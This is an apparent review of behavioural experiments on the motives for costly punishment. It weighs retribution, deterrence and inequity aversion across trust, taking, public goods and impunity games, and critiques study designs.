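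The last row is the evidence for retribution. When the punishment was hidden from the trustee, victims spent more on punishing the trustee's own decision than on punishing an identical transfer made by the computer, and the difference was largest when the victim got nothing back. Observers made this distinction only when the victim got nothing back. Some people also punished trustees for the computer's choices, so payoff-based motives may explain part of the hidden punishment. But those motives can't explain the extra punishment for a deliberate choice.

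People punished more when the trustee would find out. Among victims, this difference was largest after unfair transfers (*d* = 0.68), while observers spent more on open punishment across all levels of transfer (*d* = 0.66). A few men punished trustees who had returned half the money, but they spent no more when the trustee would find out. Crockett and colleagues suggest that these men wanted to do damage and had no rule to communicate.

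Retribution was stronger in victims than in observers. When a trustee had deliberately returned nothing, victims spent more on hidden punishment than observers did (*d* = 0.52). When the computer had returned nothing, victims and observers did not differ significantly (*d* = 0.25), so victims probably did not spend more because they had a stronger dislike of the trustee's higher payoff. Making punishment open rather than hidden did not have a significantly larger effect on how victims punished unfair transfers than on how observers did (*d* = 0.29), so being the victim apparently increases the desire to retaliate more than the desire to communicate.

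Openness mattered here but not in the experiments by Nadelhoffer and colleagues. One likely reason is that Crockett and colleagues compared each man with himself over many games, which makes small differences easier to detect. But this also let every participant see that the researchers were interested in secrecy, and some may have responded to that. Cost could also matter, because when punishing is free, people have little reason to cut back on punishments that achieve less of what they want.

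### What they said about their motives

The men's ratings of deterrence correlated with their behaviour (*r* = .42), but their ratings of retribution did not (*r* = .02). The measure of retributive behaviour was how much more a man spent on hidden punishment when the trustee had made the unfair transfer than when the computer had. Ratings of retribution didn't predict any other aspect of how people punished either.

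The contrast is less certain than the two figures suggest. The published significance levels imply that the correlations use data from about 45 of the 111 men. With so few people, the true correlation for retribution could be as high as .3. The average retribution rating was also so low that most participants must have answered near the bottom of the scale, and ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The difference between the two correlations only just reached significance (p = .05).

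### What openness adds

The extra spending in the open condition can't all be attributed to deterrence, because a punisher may also want to express her anger or make the offender feel bad. As evidence for the second motive, Crockett and colleagues cite experiments in which people shared more money when they expected a written message from the recipient, presumably to avoid hurtful criticism.

A wish to hurt the offender's feelings because of what he did is retributive. If that wish explains the extra punishment in the open condition, the hidden condition understates retribution, because it captures only the wish to see him lose money. A punisher might also want him to understand why he lost money, a motive that Molnar and colleagues have studied by attaching explanations to punishment.

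An experiment can hide the punishment from the offender but let somebody else find out about it. Twardawski and Hilbig (2020) did this in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, with 238 pupils aged 9 to 12 in three German schools. The children imagined a chatroom in which a "distributor" has ten piggy banks and gives some of them to a "receiver". The child has five piggy banks of her own. Nobody knows how many coins a piggy bank holds until the child opens them all. She can then spend her coins to take away the distributor's, and each coin she spends removes two. There is also a bystander, who takes no part.

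The distributor always ended up with 24 coins, the receiver with 6 and the child with 10, but the explanation for this split varied by condition. In the control condition, the distributor shared the ten piggy banks equally and got more coins by luck. In the other three conditions, he gave away only two of the ten. The researchers told the children which people would find out about the punishment.

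| Condition | Who learns of the punishment | Coins spent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Control (fair distributor) | Neither distributor nor bystander | 4.55 |
| Hidden | Neither distributor nor bystander | 5.10 |
| Private | The distributor | 6.18 |
| Public | The bystander | 6.38 |

Unfairness alone added about half a coin (*d* = 0.19). Telling the distributor added about one more (*d* = 0.37), and telling the bystander instead added slightly more than that (*d* = 0.40). When only the bystander was told, the distributor never learned of the punishment and was anonymous to the bystander, so the children can't have spent the extra coins to make him feel bad. Twardawski and Hilbig conclude that the children wanted to discourage others from behaving unfairly, which is general deterrence.

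There are two serious reasons for caution. The children knew that the other players were imaginary, so spending coins cost them nothing. This may be why they spent an average of 4.55 of their 10 coins punishing a distributor who had done nothing wrong. They also all went through the conditions in the same order (control, hidden, private, public), and average spending rose at every step. Spending could have risen because the children became bolder with each round, or because they noticed that the experimenters kept announcing bigger audiences. Mixing the order, or giving each child only one condition, would have separated these explanations from an effect of the conditions themselves.

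The control condition also differs from the one in the trust game. The children's distributor made a fair choice. A child might reward his fairness by not punishing him, which would widen the gap between the control and hidden conditions even if she had no particular wish to punish unfairness. A computer that makes the whole decision gives a more neutral baseline.

In *Children punish third parties to satisfy both consequentialist and retributive motives*, Julia Marshall, Daniel Yudkin and Molly Crockett report two studies with 251 younger children, aged about five to seven, who had to give up something real to punish. The children wanted retribution but were more willing to punish when the wrongdoer would learn from it, as Neuroscience News reported in *Children More Willing to Punish if the Wrongdoer Is ‘Taught a Lesson’*. Imaginary coins are therefore less likely to explain all of the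 result in the German schools, although the younger children's wish to teach a lesson may still have included a wish to make the wrongdoer feel bad.

### Changing when the target finds out

Another approach lets the target learn of the punishment in every condition and varies only whether it can influence him. In *Third-Party Punishment*, Tan and Xiao (2018) used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation paid 30 tokens each and mutual defection 20, while a lone defector earned 40 and his partner 15. Each player could then propose to punish the other, for a fee of 5 tokens, and a third party decided whether to approve and how large the fine should be.

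Some third parties knew that the players would see their punishment decisions before choosing whether to cooperate. The others knew that the players would see these decisions only afterwards, when a fine could no longer change anyone's choice. The players learned about the punishment either way, so a third party who only wanted to express disapproval had the same reason to punish in both versions.

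Individual third parties punished defectors about equally in the two versions. Groups of three, who discussed each decision by electronic chat, approved punishment more often when it could still deter. The result for individuals suggests openness may appeal to punishers for reasons other than deterrence. But each version had only 31 individuals, and the third parties paid nothing for the punishments they approved. Defectors could also learn something for life outside the game from a fine that came too late to affect it.

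### Building a hidden condition

The experiments hid a fine from its target in three ways. Nadelhoffer and colleagues left the target unaware that he was due any money. This is simple, but their two conditions then differed in more than secrecy, because taking a bonus someone doesn't expect may seem gentler than taking one he is counting on. The trust game hid the fine behind an unknown multiplier and an unknown transfer by the computer, which keeps the loss the same in both conditions but requires long instructions. The piggy banks are easier to understand. Some of them could be empty, so even a distributor left with four coins, the fewest possible after the heaviest punishment, might only have been unlucky.

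The experimenter also has to decide what everyone else will learn about the punishment. Even if it is hidden from the person punished, a victim or bystander may find out about it, and the punisher may be acting to impress or warn them. In the children's game, the receiver didn't hear about the punishment in any condition.

Punishers need to understand whether the person they punish will find out before they choose. Crockett and colleagues required punishers to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment before the first game, and Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded 13 of the 193 people who started their third study for failing comprehension checks. Twardawski and Hilbig gave no quiz because they didn't want the classroom to feel like an examination. They tested the materials on six children beforehand, and the pupils later rated the tasks as easy to understand (4.38 out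 of 5), though a child could give that rating without understanding who would find out about the punishment.

A good quiz can't make up for careless wording. In the third study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, the general description allowed the second player to destroy 0, 10 or 20 tokens, but the decision screen listed 0, 5 or 10. A punisher who noticed might reasonably have doubted the other instructions too.

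The experimenter should also avoid deception. Withholding a fact from the target is different from telling him something false, and the trust game shows that withholding can be enough. If researchers invent the targets or secretly reveal a "hidden" punishment, participants who find out will have reason to distrust the next experiment, and they may tell others. Distrust is a particular problem here because the test depends on participants believing a promise of secrecy.

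Participants may doubt a procedure even when it is honest. Tan and Xiao collected the third parties' decisions before anyone played the prisoner's dilemma, and recognised that participants might doubt the game would take place. They relied on their laboratory's ban on deception and emailed the third parties whose decisions they later used. Nadelhoffer and colleagues told participants in their third study that psychologists sometimes deceive people but economists do not, and that everything in the instructions was true.

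Doubt about secrecy can distort the results even when everyone has passed the quiz. Suppose a punisher would spend *r* tokens if she were certain that the target would never find out, and an extra *k* if she were certain that he would. If she thinks he will find out with probability *q*, and her extra spending is proportional to that probability, she spends *r* + *qk* in the hidden condition and *r* + *k* in the open one, a difference of (1 − *q*)*k*. With *r* = 3, *k* = 2 and *q* = 0.25, she spends 3.5 tokens in the hidden condition and 5 in the open one. The experimenter then attributes half a token to motives that don't require the target to know, when it came from motives that do.

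The experimenter can estimate *q* by asking punishers, immediately after their hidden decisions, how likely they think the target is to find out. If those who answer "no chance" still punish deliberate unfairness more than the same outcome produced by a computer, suspicion that the target will find out can't explain the difference.

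## Separating the harm done from the inequality it leaves

A fine lowers its target's payoff even if he never hears about it, so a victim who ended up with less than the person who cheated her might pay for the fine just to close the gap. The computer control in the trust game addressed this by keeping the gap but removing the culprit. Experimenters can also keep the offence the same and change who ends up ahead.

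### A formula for disliking inequality

To predict when inequity aversion leads someone to punish, we need to know how much she dislikes a gap. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, from 1999, player *i*'s utility in a game with one other player, *j*, is:

*U*ᵢ = πᵢ − α · max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β · max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

The first term is her own payoff. The second subtracts α for every unit by which the other player's payoff exceeds hers, and is zero if he doesn't have more. The third subtracts β for every unit by which her payoff exceeds his. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind bothers her at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β is at least 0 but less than 1. Someone with a β above 1 would throw away her own money to shrink her lead. Someone with a negative β enjoys her lead, which is the narrower form of spite.

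In the taking game, for example, the victim can pay 10 pence to fine the thief 30. If the theft leaves her with 50 and the thief with 70, her utility is 50 − 20α. If she punishes, both have 40, so her utility is 40. She gains by punishing if α is more than 0.5.

| After the theft (victim–thief) | After punishment | Utility if she doesn't punish | Utility if she does | Punishing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
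| 50–90 | 40–60 | 50 − 40α | 40 − 20α | α > 0.5 |
| 50–70 | 40–40 | 50 − 20α | 40 | α > 0.5 |
| 50–50 | 40–20 | 50 | 40 − 20β | Never |
| 50–30 | 40–0 | 50 − 20β | 40 − 40β | Never |

"Never" holds if β isn't negative, but a player who enjoyed being ahead enough (β below −0.5) would pay in the last two cases as well.

The threshold is the same for 50–90 and 50–70 because in both, a 10-pence fee narrows the gap by 20 pence. As long as the fine doesn't push the thief below the victim, punishing is worth the fee if α is greater than the fee divided by the difference between fine and fee. The threshold is 1 if the fine is twice the fee, 0.5 if it is three times the fee and a third if it is four times. If fee and fine are equal, no α is high enough.

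Many people may be close to the threshold of 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt originally estimated that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent 0.5, 30 per cent 1 and 10 per cent 4. On these figures, only 40 per cent would clearly want to punish at the usual ratio, and another 30 per cent would be indifferent. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. The estimates varied widely, and about 40 per cent of those for α were zero or negative. An experimenter who sees little punishment at a ratio of 1 to 3 therefore can't conclude that people don't mind being behind, because someone with an α of 0.4 does mind, but not enough to pay to punish.

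### Paying to reduce random incomes

If people dislike inequality itself, some should pay to reduce it even when nobody has done anything wrong. In *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), Dawes, Fowler and colleagues tested this with a game. They put 120 students at the University of California, Davis, into groups of four, and a computer gave each member a random income. Everyone saw all four incomes and could then buy tokens for 1 unit each. A negative token took 3 units from another member, and a positive token gave another member 3. The groups changed after each of the five rounds, and no two people played together twice.

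Over the five rounds, 68 per cent of participants reduced somebody's income at least once, and 74 per cent increased somebody's. Members whose income was at least 10 units above the others' average received 8.9 negative tokens in a typical round, while those at least 10 units below that average received 1.6. For each unit of income above the others' average, a member lost about three quarters of a unit. Nobody had earned or stolen anything, so neither revenge nor a norm of cooperation can easily explain this pattern.

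In a questionnaire afterwards, 75 per cent of participants said they would be at least somewhat annoyed if they had received 23 tokens and met a group member who had received 37. Those who reported annoyance or anger had spent 26 per cent more on reducing high incomes. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) later had the same people play both an income game and a public goods game, and those who cared more about equal incomes were also more willing to punish free-riders.

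Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, offers another explanation for the random-income results. Everyone could give as well as take, so participants may have expected rich members to be stingy and punished them in advance. Dawes and colleagues found that the tokens people received in one round didn't affect the negative tokens they sent in the next, but this only rules out retaliation for earlier rounds. Some behaviour also had nothing to do with equality, such as below-average earners sending negative tokens to other below-average earners 12 per cent of the time.

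### The same loss with different outcomes

The random-income game has inequality but no offence, so it can't show how much of the punishment of real offenders comes from inequality. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) addressed this with the taking game. The victim always started with 70 cents and lost 20 if her partner chose to take them. The partner started with 10, 30 or 70 cents, so after taking he had 30, 50 or 90 cents to her 50. She could pay 10 cents to destroy 30 of his.

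Raihani and McAuliffe recruited 560 people on Mechanical Turk, half of them as potential victims. Overall, 24 per cent punished a partner who had taken money, compared with 12 per cent when the partner had taken nothing. Taking money made punishment more likely only when the taker ended up with more than the victim, not when he ended up with the same or less. The researchers concluded that people punish cheats because they dislike having less than them, and found no evidence that people punish to retaliate for a loss.

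This is what the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The experiment split 280 potential victims among six situations, about 47 in each, so it could easily have missed a modest desire for revenge. It also had no situation in which the partner ended up richer than the participant without taking anything, so it couldn't rule out that people punish theft but are more lenient towards thieves who are poorer than they are.

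### Equal fees and fines

*Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality* (Bone and Raihani, 2015) reports a much larger version of the experiment, with 2,456 potential victims, all in the United States. The victim started with $1.10 and again lost 20 cents to theft. The researchers varied the partner's starting money so that the partner ended up behind, level or ahead by different amounts. This time, victims could buy up to four points of punishment at 5 cents each. Each point destroyed 15 cents of the partner's money for some victims and only 5 cents for others.

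Victims whose fine only equalled their fee provide a direct test for revenge.

| Victims who punished | Partner took nothing | Partner took but didn't end up ahead | Partner took and ended up ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine three times the fee | 4% | 19% | 34% |
| Fine equal to the fee | 3% | 6% | 10% |

With the larger fine, victims punished thieves who hadn't got ahead more often than they punished innocent partners, which contradicts the 2012 result. They also punished thieves more than innocent partners when the fine only equalled the fee. Some people therefore wanted revenge. But few would pay for it when the fine only equalled the fee, and even when the thief had ended up richer than they were, only 10 per cent of victims punished.

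The table gives a reason not to treat the drop from 34 to 10 per cent as the share of punishment that comes from inequity aversion. Among victims whose partner had taken money without getting ahead, punishment fell from 19 to 6 per cent, which is almost as steep in proportion, although these victims were not behind their partners. The smaller fine also makes revenge worse value, because each cent destroyed costs three times as much. An experimenter can't avoid this by adjusting the amounts, because moving from a ratio of 1 to 3 to a ratio of 1 to 1 has to change the fee, the fine or both. It is safer to compare the punishment of guilty and innocent partners at the same ratio.

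The amounts victims chose give better evidence for a wish for equality. With the larger fine, each point closed the gap by 10 cents, so a victim who was 20 cents behind needed two points to catch up. When thieves had ended up ahead, victims who punished chose the amount that made payoffs equal more often than any other amount, and they were about as likely to do so when it was expensive as when it was cheap. The theft was always 20 cents, so someone who only wanted to match the punishment to the theft had no reason to adjust it to the gap. Bone and Raihani also considered whether victims were just angrier about larger gaps. In that case, victims with the smaller fine should have picked the same numbers of points as those with the larger fine. They picked those numbers less often, although only 37 of them punished in these situations.

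Victims who punished a thief who had not ended up ahead of them usually chose the harshest option. They may have wanted revenge, if revenge is more satisfying when it does more damage, but the harshest option also gave them the largest possible lead over the thief. A yes-or-no choice would not have distinguished victims who stopped at equality from victims who punished as much as they could.

Falk and colleagues had already used equal fees and fines in their three-player game, and people kept punishing there too. Dawes and colleagues objected that such punishment can still reduce inequality in a group. Suppose two investors have 24 tokens each and a free-rider has 44. If one investor spends 4 tokens to destroy 4 of the free-rider's, the payoffs become 20, 24 and 40. The punisher still trails the free-rider by 20 tokens, but the standard deviation of payoffs falls from 9.4 to 8.6. Someone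 who cares about the spread of payoffs across the group might want this. The Fehr–Schmidt formula gives the punisher no reason to do it, because it counts only the gaps between her payoff and each of the others', and she now trails the other investor as well. The objection doesn't apply to two-player games, where equal losses leave the spread unchanged.

### Why two similar experiments disagreed

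Bone and Raihani suggested two reasons why their result conflicted with the earlier one. A fall from $1.10 to $0.90 may feel bigger than a fall from $0.70 to $0.50, because the first digit changes. They had also recruited only Americans, while the 2012 sample included many people from India.

Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, tested both explanations with 1,200 potential victims. They also tested a third, that punishing had been cheaper relative to the victim's money. Victims started with $0.70, $1.10 or $1.30. When the partner took money but didn't end up with more than the victim, between 10 and 16 per cent of victims punished at each starting sum, and the differences weren't significant. The size of the starting sum was therefore an unlikely explanation.

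Punishment rates differed greatly between countries. In the United States, 11 per cent of victims punished a thief who had not got ahead and 27 per cent punished one who had. In India, the figures were 19 and 50 per cent. Indian participants also punished innocent partners about as often as they punished thieves who had not got ahead. Bone and colleagues found the same patterns when they returned to the 2012 data, which included 130 potential victims from India and 97 from the United States. The original experiment had combined people who responded to theft itself with people who punished guilty and innocent partners at similar rates unless they were behind. In such a small sample, this hid the response to theft.

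We shouldn't conclude much about India from this, because the 2016 experiment had only 176 Indian victims, all online workers, and 20 cents may not mean the same in both countries. The finding still matters for method, since two motives held by different people in a mixed sample can look like one motive shared by everyone. Bone and colleagues suggest that the Indian participants were competing for status. They propose testing this by making the fee for punishing equal to the fine it imposes, so that a competitive punisher would gain no advantage.

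In the 2012 design, a thief who ended up ahead had started level with the victim, so victims could have been angry that he had spoiled an equal division. Bone and colleagues' experiment also included a version in which the thief started behind and overtook the victim by stealing. Victims didn't punish him noticeably less.

### Inequality without a theft

Marczyk pointed out that in all these taking games, a partner could get ahead of the victim only by taking her money. He separated the loss from the inequality in an experiment with 309 Americans. Each participant had 100 points and was told that another player had done one of three things: taken 20 of the participant's points, destroyed 20 of them without gaining anything, or added 20 points to his own total without anyone losing any. The other player's starting total varied so that he finished behind, level with or ahead of the participant.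 The participant could then deduct 30 points from him without giving up any points.

| Participants who deducted points | Other player finished behind | Level | Other player finished ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| He took 20 points | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| He destroyed 20 points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| He gained 20 points harmlessly | 19% | 14% | 18% |

Inequality clearly affected punishment only when the other player had taken points. It had no significant effect on the punishment of destruction and no visible effect on the punishment of harmless gains. Marczyk concluded that people mainly punish others for causing losses, and that inequality matters only when one person has gained at another's expense.

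The bottom right figure is hard to reconcile with the Fehr–Schmidt formula. In that case, the participant had 100 points and the other player 120, and a free deduction would leave them at 100 and 90. Anyone who disliked being behind at least as much as being ahead should have made the deduction. By Fehr and Schmidt's original estimates, 70 per cent of people would do so, but only 18 per cent did. The formula also can't explain why about half of participants deducted points from someone who had harmed them but was now level with them, since the deduction created inequality.

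But the comparison between taking and harmless gains isn't quite fair. Marczyk kept the gains and losses at 20 points, so a player who got ahead by taking points finished 40 points above the participant, while one who made a harmless gain finished only 20 above. Each figure also comes from roughly 35 people, so the study could have missed an increase of 15 percentage points in the punishment of harmless gains.

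Paul Deutchman and three colleagues, including Raihani and McAuliffe, tested a different kind of inequality without theft. As Deutchman (2020) describes in *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, they paired thousands of people online and had them make decisions about real money. In one version, a player could steal from a partner. In the other, a player could give a partner some money at no cost to himself, and if he refused, the money disappeared. Victims paid to punish thieves, but people were also more likely to punish when they had less than a partner who hadn't stolen anything. The journal article's title describes punishment as strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion.

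Refusing a gift is less innocent than making a harmless gain. A player who lets money vanish when he could have given it to someone else at no cost to himself has been unkind, and someone might want to punish him for that. This unkindness can't easily explain why punishment rose when the refuser had more money, because the refusal was the same, though a refusal from someone richer may seem meaner. To rule this out, the experimenter would need a version in which a computer withholds the gift.

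### Correcting the gap before anyone punishes

Another way to test for inequity aversion is to have a neutral rule reduce the inequality after the offence. A victim who objects only to the inequality then has less reason to punish, while one who wants revenge has as much as before. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, had 320 people in Nice play a single round of a public goods game in groups of four. Some groups started with equal money and others with very unequal amounts, from 43 to 520 units. After players contributed, a tax in half of the groups took the same proportion of everyone's money and shared the proceeds equally. Players then learned that they could punish one another, with each unit they spent removing three from the target.

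The tax didn't significantly reduce the punishment of free-riders. A questionnaire on inequality aversion didn't predict punishment either, though Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that it may not measure the relevant kind. They did find that the tax affected who was punished. In groups that started unequal and paid no tax, free-riders received about 3.1 more punishment points for each extra 100 units of their payoff. With the tax, the increase was 0.7 and not significant. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

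It's also unclear how much inequality the tax removed. The article gives the rate as 1.3, which would turn the richest member of a group into the poorest. If this is a misprint for 1/3, two thirds of every gap between players remained, and those who disliked inequality still had much of it left to correct.

### Reconciling the results

Some of the disagreement comes from whether punishment was free. When Marczyk made it free, between 39 and 75 per cent of participants punished someone who had taken their points. When Bone and Raihani charged for it, 19 to 34 per cent did. People can act on preferences too weak to pay for when punishment is free, which should have made a dislike of inequality easier to detect. Yet Marczyk found surprisingly little evidence of one after harmless gains. Some people also deduct points for no particular reason when it is free, which may account for some of the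 14 to 19 per cent who punished a player who had done them no harm.

Small stakes could work the other way, by understating inequity aversion more than they understate revenge. Marczyk's 20 points were worth 5 cents. Being 5 cents behind hardly makes a person poor, but taking 5 cents from them is still theft. The other experiments used losses of only 20 cents, and Bone and colleagues compared too narrow a range of starting sums to settle the question.

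Marczyk also made up the other player and paid everyone the full 25 cents, whatever they decided. He argued that real players would rarely destroy points for no gain, so he couldn't have collected enough decisions without deception. Participants who saw through the deception had no reason to care about the loss or the inequality. Their doubts would tend to shrink the differences between conditions, so the deception probably doesn't explain the large difference he found between theft and harmless gain. It could, however, have hidden a small effect of inequality.

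The American results agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Theft provokes some punishment even when it leaves the thief no better off than the victim, which is good evidence that inequity aversion isn't the only motive. Punishment rises when the thief ends up ahead: from 19 to 34 per cent in the 2015 experiment, from 11 to 27 per cent in 2016, and from 47 to 75 per cent in Marczyk's. The evidence that people punish inequality when no offence caused it is weaker. Dawes and colleagues found such punishment, Marczyk didn't, and Deutchman and his colleagues found a little after an unkind refusal.

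It is still unclear why victims punish more often when the thief gets ahead. They may want to catch up with him, or they may find theft by a richer person less excusable. Marczyk's participants didn't rate taking as significantly more immoral when it put the taker ahead, which counts against the second explanation. But if victims only wanted to catch up, the rise should disappear when the fine equals the fee. In the 2015 experiment, it shrank to 4 percentage points (from 6% to 10%) and was no longer significant, but it was proportionally about as large as the rise from 19% to 34%. The amounts people chose are the best evidence that many of them wanted equality itself.

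### Choosing endowments, fines and offences

An experimenter can separate harm from inequality by using four situations that share only two sets of final payoffs. The table lists the participant's money first. She can pay 10 to destroy 30.

| Starting payoffs | What the other player does | Final payoffs | Would revenge lead her to punish? | Would inequity aversion (α > 0.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
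| 70–50 | Takes 20 from her | 50–70 | Yes | Yes |
| 70–30 | Takes 20 from her | 50–50 | Yes | No |
| 50–50 | Collects 20 from the experimenter | 50–70 | No | Yes |
| 50–50 | Nothing | 50–50 | No | No |

The participant has 50 at the end of every version, so the fee is always the same share of her money. The gaps also match, unlike those in Marczyk's experiment. Suppose that 34 per cent of participants punish when there is both harm and inequality, 19 per cent when there is only harm, 8 per cent when there is only inequality, and 4 per cent when there is neither. Harm alone then adds 15 percentage points to the 4 per cent who punish when there is neither, and inequality alone adds 4. Together they add 30, which is 11 more than the sum of their separate effects, so inequality would matter more when somebody had caused it by doing harm.

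Starting payoffs can also affect how deserving the other player seems. A player who starts with 30 to the participant's 70 may seem to need the money, so she may forgive him. Marczyk predicts that inequality will matter less if players earn their starting money instead of receiving it by chance, because poorer players would then get less sympathy. Comparing earned and random starting money would test this.

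The experimenter should include both a fine of three times the fee and a fine equal to it, each with an innocent partner as a baseline. Claessens and colleagues included an equal-fee game and a computer-controlled one among the six games each participant played. Fixed fines are easier to interpret than percentages. Raihani and Bshary note that when a punishment point removes a percentage of the target's earnings, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, it does more damage to free-riders than to cooperators because free-riders have more to lose. At 10 per cent a point, the same fee removes 4 tokens from someone with 40 but only 2 from someone with 20. A punisher who only wanted to do as much damage as possible would therefore target free-riders and seem to be enforcing cooperation.

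Graded fines are worth the extra complexity if one fine makes the payoffs exactly equal and others leave the partner with less than the punisher. The experimenter should vary the payoff gap while keeping the amount stolen the same, since otherwise a fine that matches the gap might also match the theft. Participants need to see how each fine would change both players' payoffs before they choose. Bone and colleagues showed them pictures of both players' payoffs at the start, after the partner's decision and after any punishment.

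An experiment can create harm without inequality by letting the other player take money from the participant and end up level with her, or by letting him pay to destroy some of her money so that both lose. Inequality without harm is harder to create because people can find fault with most ways of getting ahead. The participant is most likely to blame a player who is ahead because he refused to give her money, less likely to blame one who took money from the experimenter, and has nobody to blame for a lottery. If she still pays to reduce a lottery winner's money, revenge can't be her reason, but she might want to be ahead of him rather than level. Offering her both a fine that would make them equal and a larger one that would put her ahead would help distinguish these two motives.

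## Impunity games, where refusing an unfair offer costs the proposer nothing

In the experiments described so far, costly punishment always took something from the target. In the impunity game, the responder cannot harm the proposer, who keeps his share even if she refuses. In the private version, she cannot tell him anything either. The table shows the payoffs for an offer of 20 points out of 100, with the proposer's payoff first.

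| Game | If she accepts | If she refuses | Does the proposer learn of the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 80–20 | 0–0 | Yes |
| Impunity | 80–20 | 80–0 | Yes |
| Private impunity | 80–20 | 80–0 | No |

Most motives for punishment give the responder no reason to refuse in either version. If she dislikes having less than the proposer, refusing only widens the gap, from 60 points to 80. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, she would lose her 20 points and another 20α for the wider gap, so refusing always leaves her worse off, however much she minds being behind. If she wants him to lose money, out of retribution or spite, refusing doesn't achieve that. It also doesn't deter him, because low offers remain as profitable as before. He may feel embarrassed if he learns of the refusal, but in the private version he never does.

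### How often people refuse

Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, describe an experiment that Bolton and Zwick published in 1995. Ten proposers and ten responders played ten rounds of an impunity game, and no pair played together more than once. In each round, the proposer either split $4 equally or chose an unequal split and kept between $2.20 and $3.80. In the last five rounds, every proposer chose the unequal split and every responder accepted it, even when it left the responder only 20 cents. Under ultimatum rules, only 30 per cent of games ended this way. In the rest, either the proposer offered an equal split or the responder refused an unequal one.

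Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers in an impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ultimatum game. The impunity game rate was similar when the proposer would never know about the refusal. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) had 15 students play ten rounds in a brain scanner. The students refused about 45 per cent of offers that gave them 300 yen or less out of 1,000.

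In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) pointed out that in some of Yamagishi's sessions an experimenter collected each participant's sealed envelope and later gave it back, so participants might have felt that he knew what they had chosen. Ma and colleagues ran their own version with 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student took an envelope containing an offer and the money into a cubicle. Students accepted by taking the money, or refused by leaving it in the envelope, which they then sealed and dropped into a ballot box. In half of the conditions the student was alone, and in the other half an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. Most of the envelopes offered 2 yuan (then about 30 US cents) out of 10, and the students refused this offer at the following rates.

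| | Proposer would learn of the refusal | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watching | 52.6% | 31.3% |

More than half of the students refused the money when either the proposer or an experimenter would know who had refused. Refusals fell only when neither would know. Even in the most private condition, the researchers would eventually find the money in the envelope, so a student could still show them that somebody had objected.

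*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) found far fewer refusals. In the experiment, 156 students at Utrecht University played 48 games with changing partners, half as proposers and half as responders. The rules switched between the ultimatum and impunity games every 12 rounds, but only the responders knew which game they were playing. Proposers could offer 50:50 or 80:20. Their only feedback was their total points at the end, so the impunity game was private.

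Responders refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game, where their anger averaged 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports that participants in another repeated experiment similarly refused unfair offers less often in the impunity game but rated them as less fair.

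Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, used a single private game with a much larger sample. They asked 1,542 online workers in the United States for the smallest offer they would accept out of 10 cents. The average was 3.96 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.08 in the impunity game. Half was the minimum for 49 per cent of people in the ultimatum game and 32 per cent in the impunity game. At least 32 per cent would therefore have refused an 80:20 split in the impunity game, even though the proposer would have kept the 80 per cent anyway.

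### Why the refusal rates differ

Wherever researchers compared the ultimatum game and the impunity game directly, people refused unfair offers less often in the impunity game, where the proposer kept his money. But estimates of how many people still refuse in the impunity game range from none to almost 60 per cent.

| Experiment | Impunity games per responder | Where the offers came from | Unfair offers refused |
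|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Zwick | 10 | Other participants | None in the last five rounds |
| Buskens and colleagues | 24 | Other participants | 6.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, fully private | 1 | The researchers | 31.3% |
| Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara | 1 | Other participants | At least 32% |
| Takagishi and colleagues | 10 | The researchers | About 45% |
| Ma and colleagues, experimenter watching | 1 | The researchers | 58–59% |

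The wording of the choice may be one reason refusal rates differ between experiments. Bolton and Zwick's players selected one of four boxes, each showing a set of payments, and the instructions didn't use the words "accept" and "reject". A player who picked a box that paid her nothing was choosing less money, without having to turn a person down as she would by rejecting an offer. According to Buskens and colleagues, Yamagishi's group attributed its higher refusal rates to this difference. But Buskens and colleagues used the words "accept" and "reject" and still found few refusals, so the words alone don't produce a high rate. They might still have some effect, which an experimenter could measure by running the same game with both wordings.

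Small stakes don't explain the pattern of refusals either. Although refusing is cheaper when less money is at stake, Bolton and Zwick's responders accepted 20 cents, while many of Yamagishi's refused 200 yen, or about $2. Stakes matter more for interpreting the minimum acceptable offers that Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara collected. In their impunity game, 61 per cent of proposers offered half, and the other offers averaged about 2 cents. A responder who insisted on half therefore gave up less than 1 cent on average. Her answer may show what she considers acceptable, but not how much she would pay to refuse anything less.

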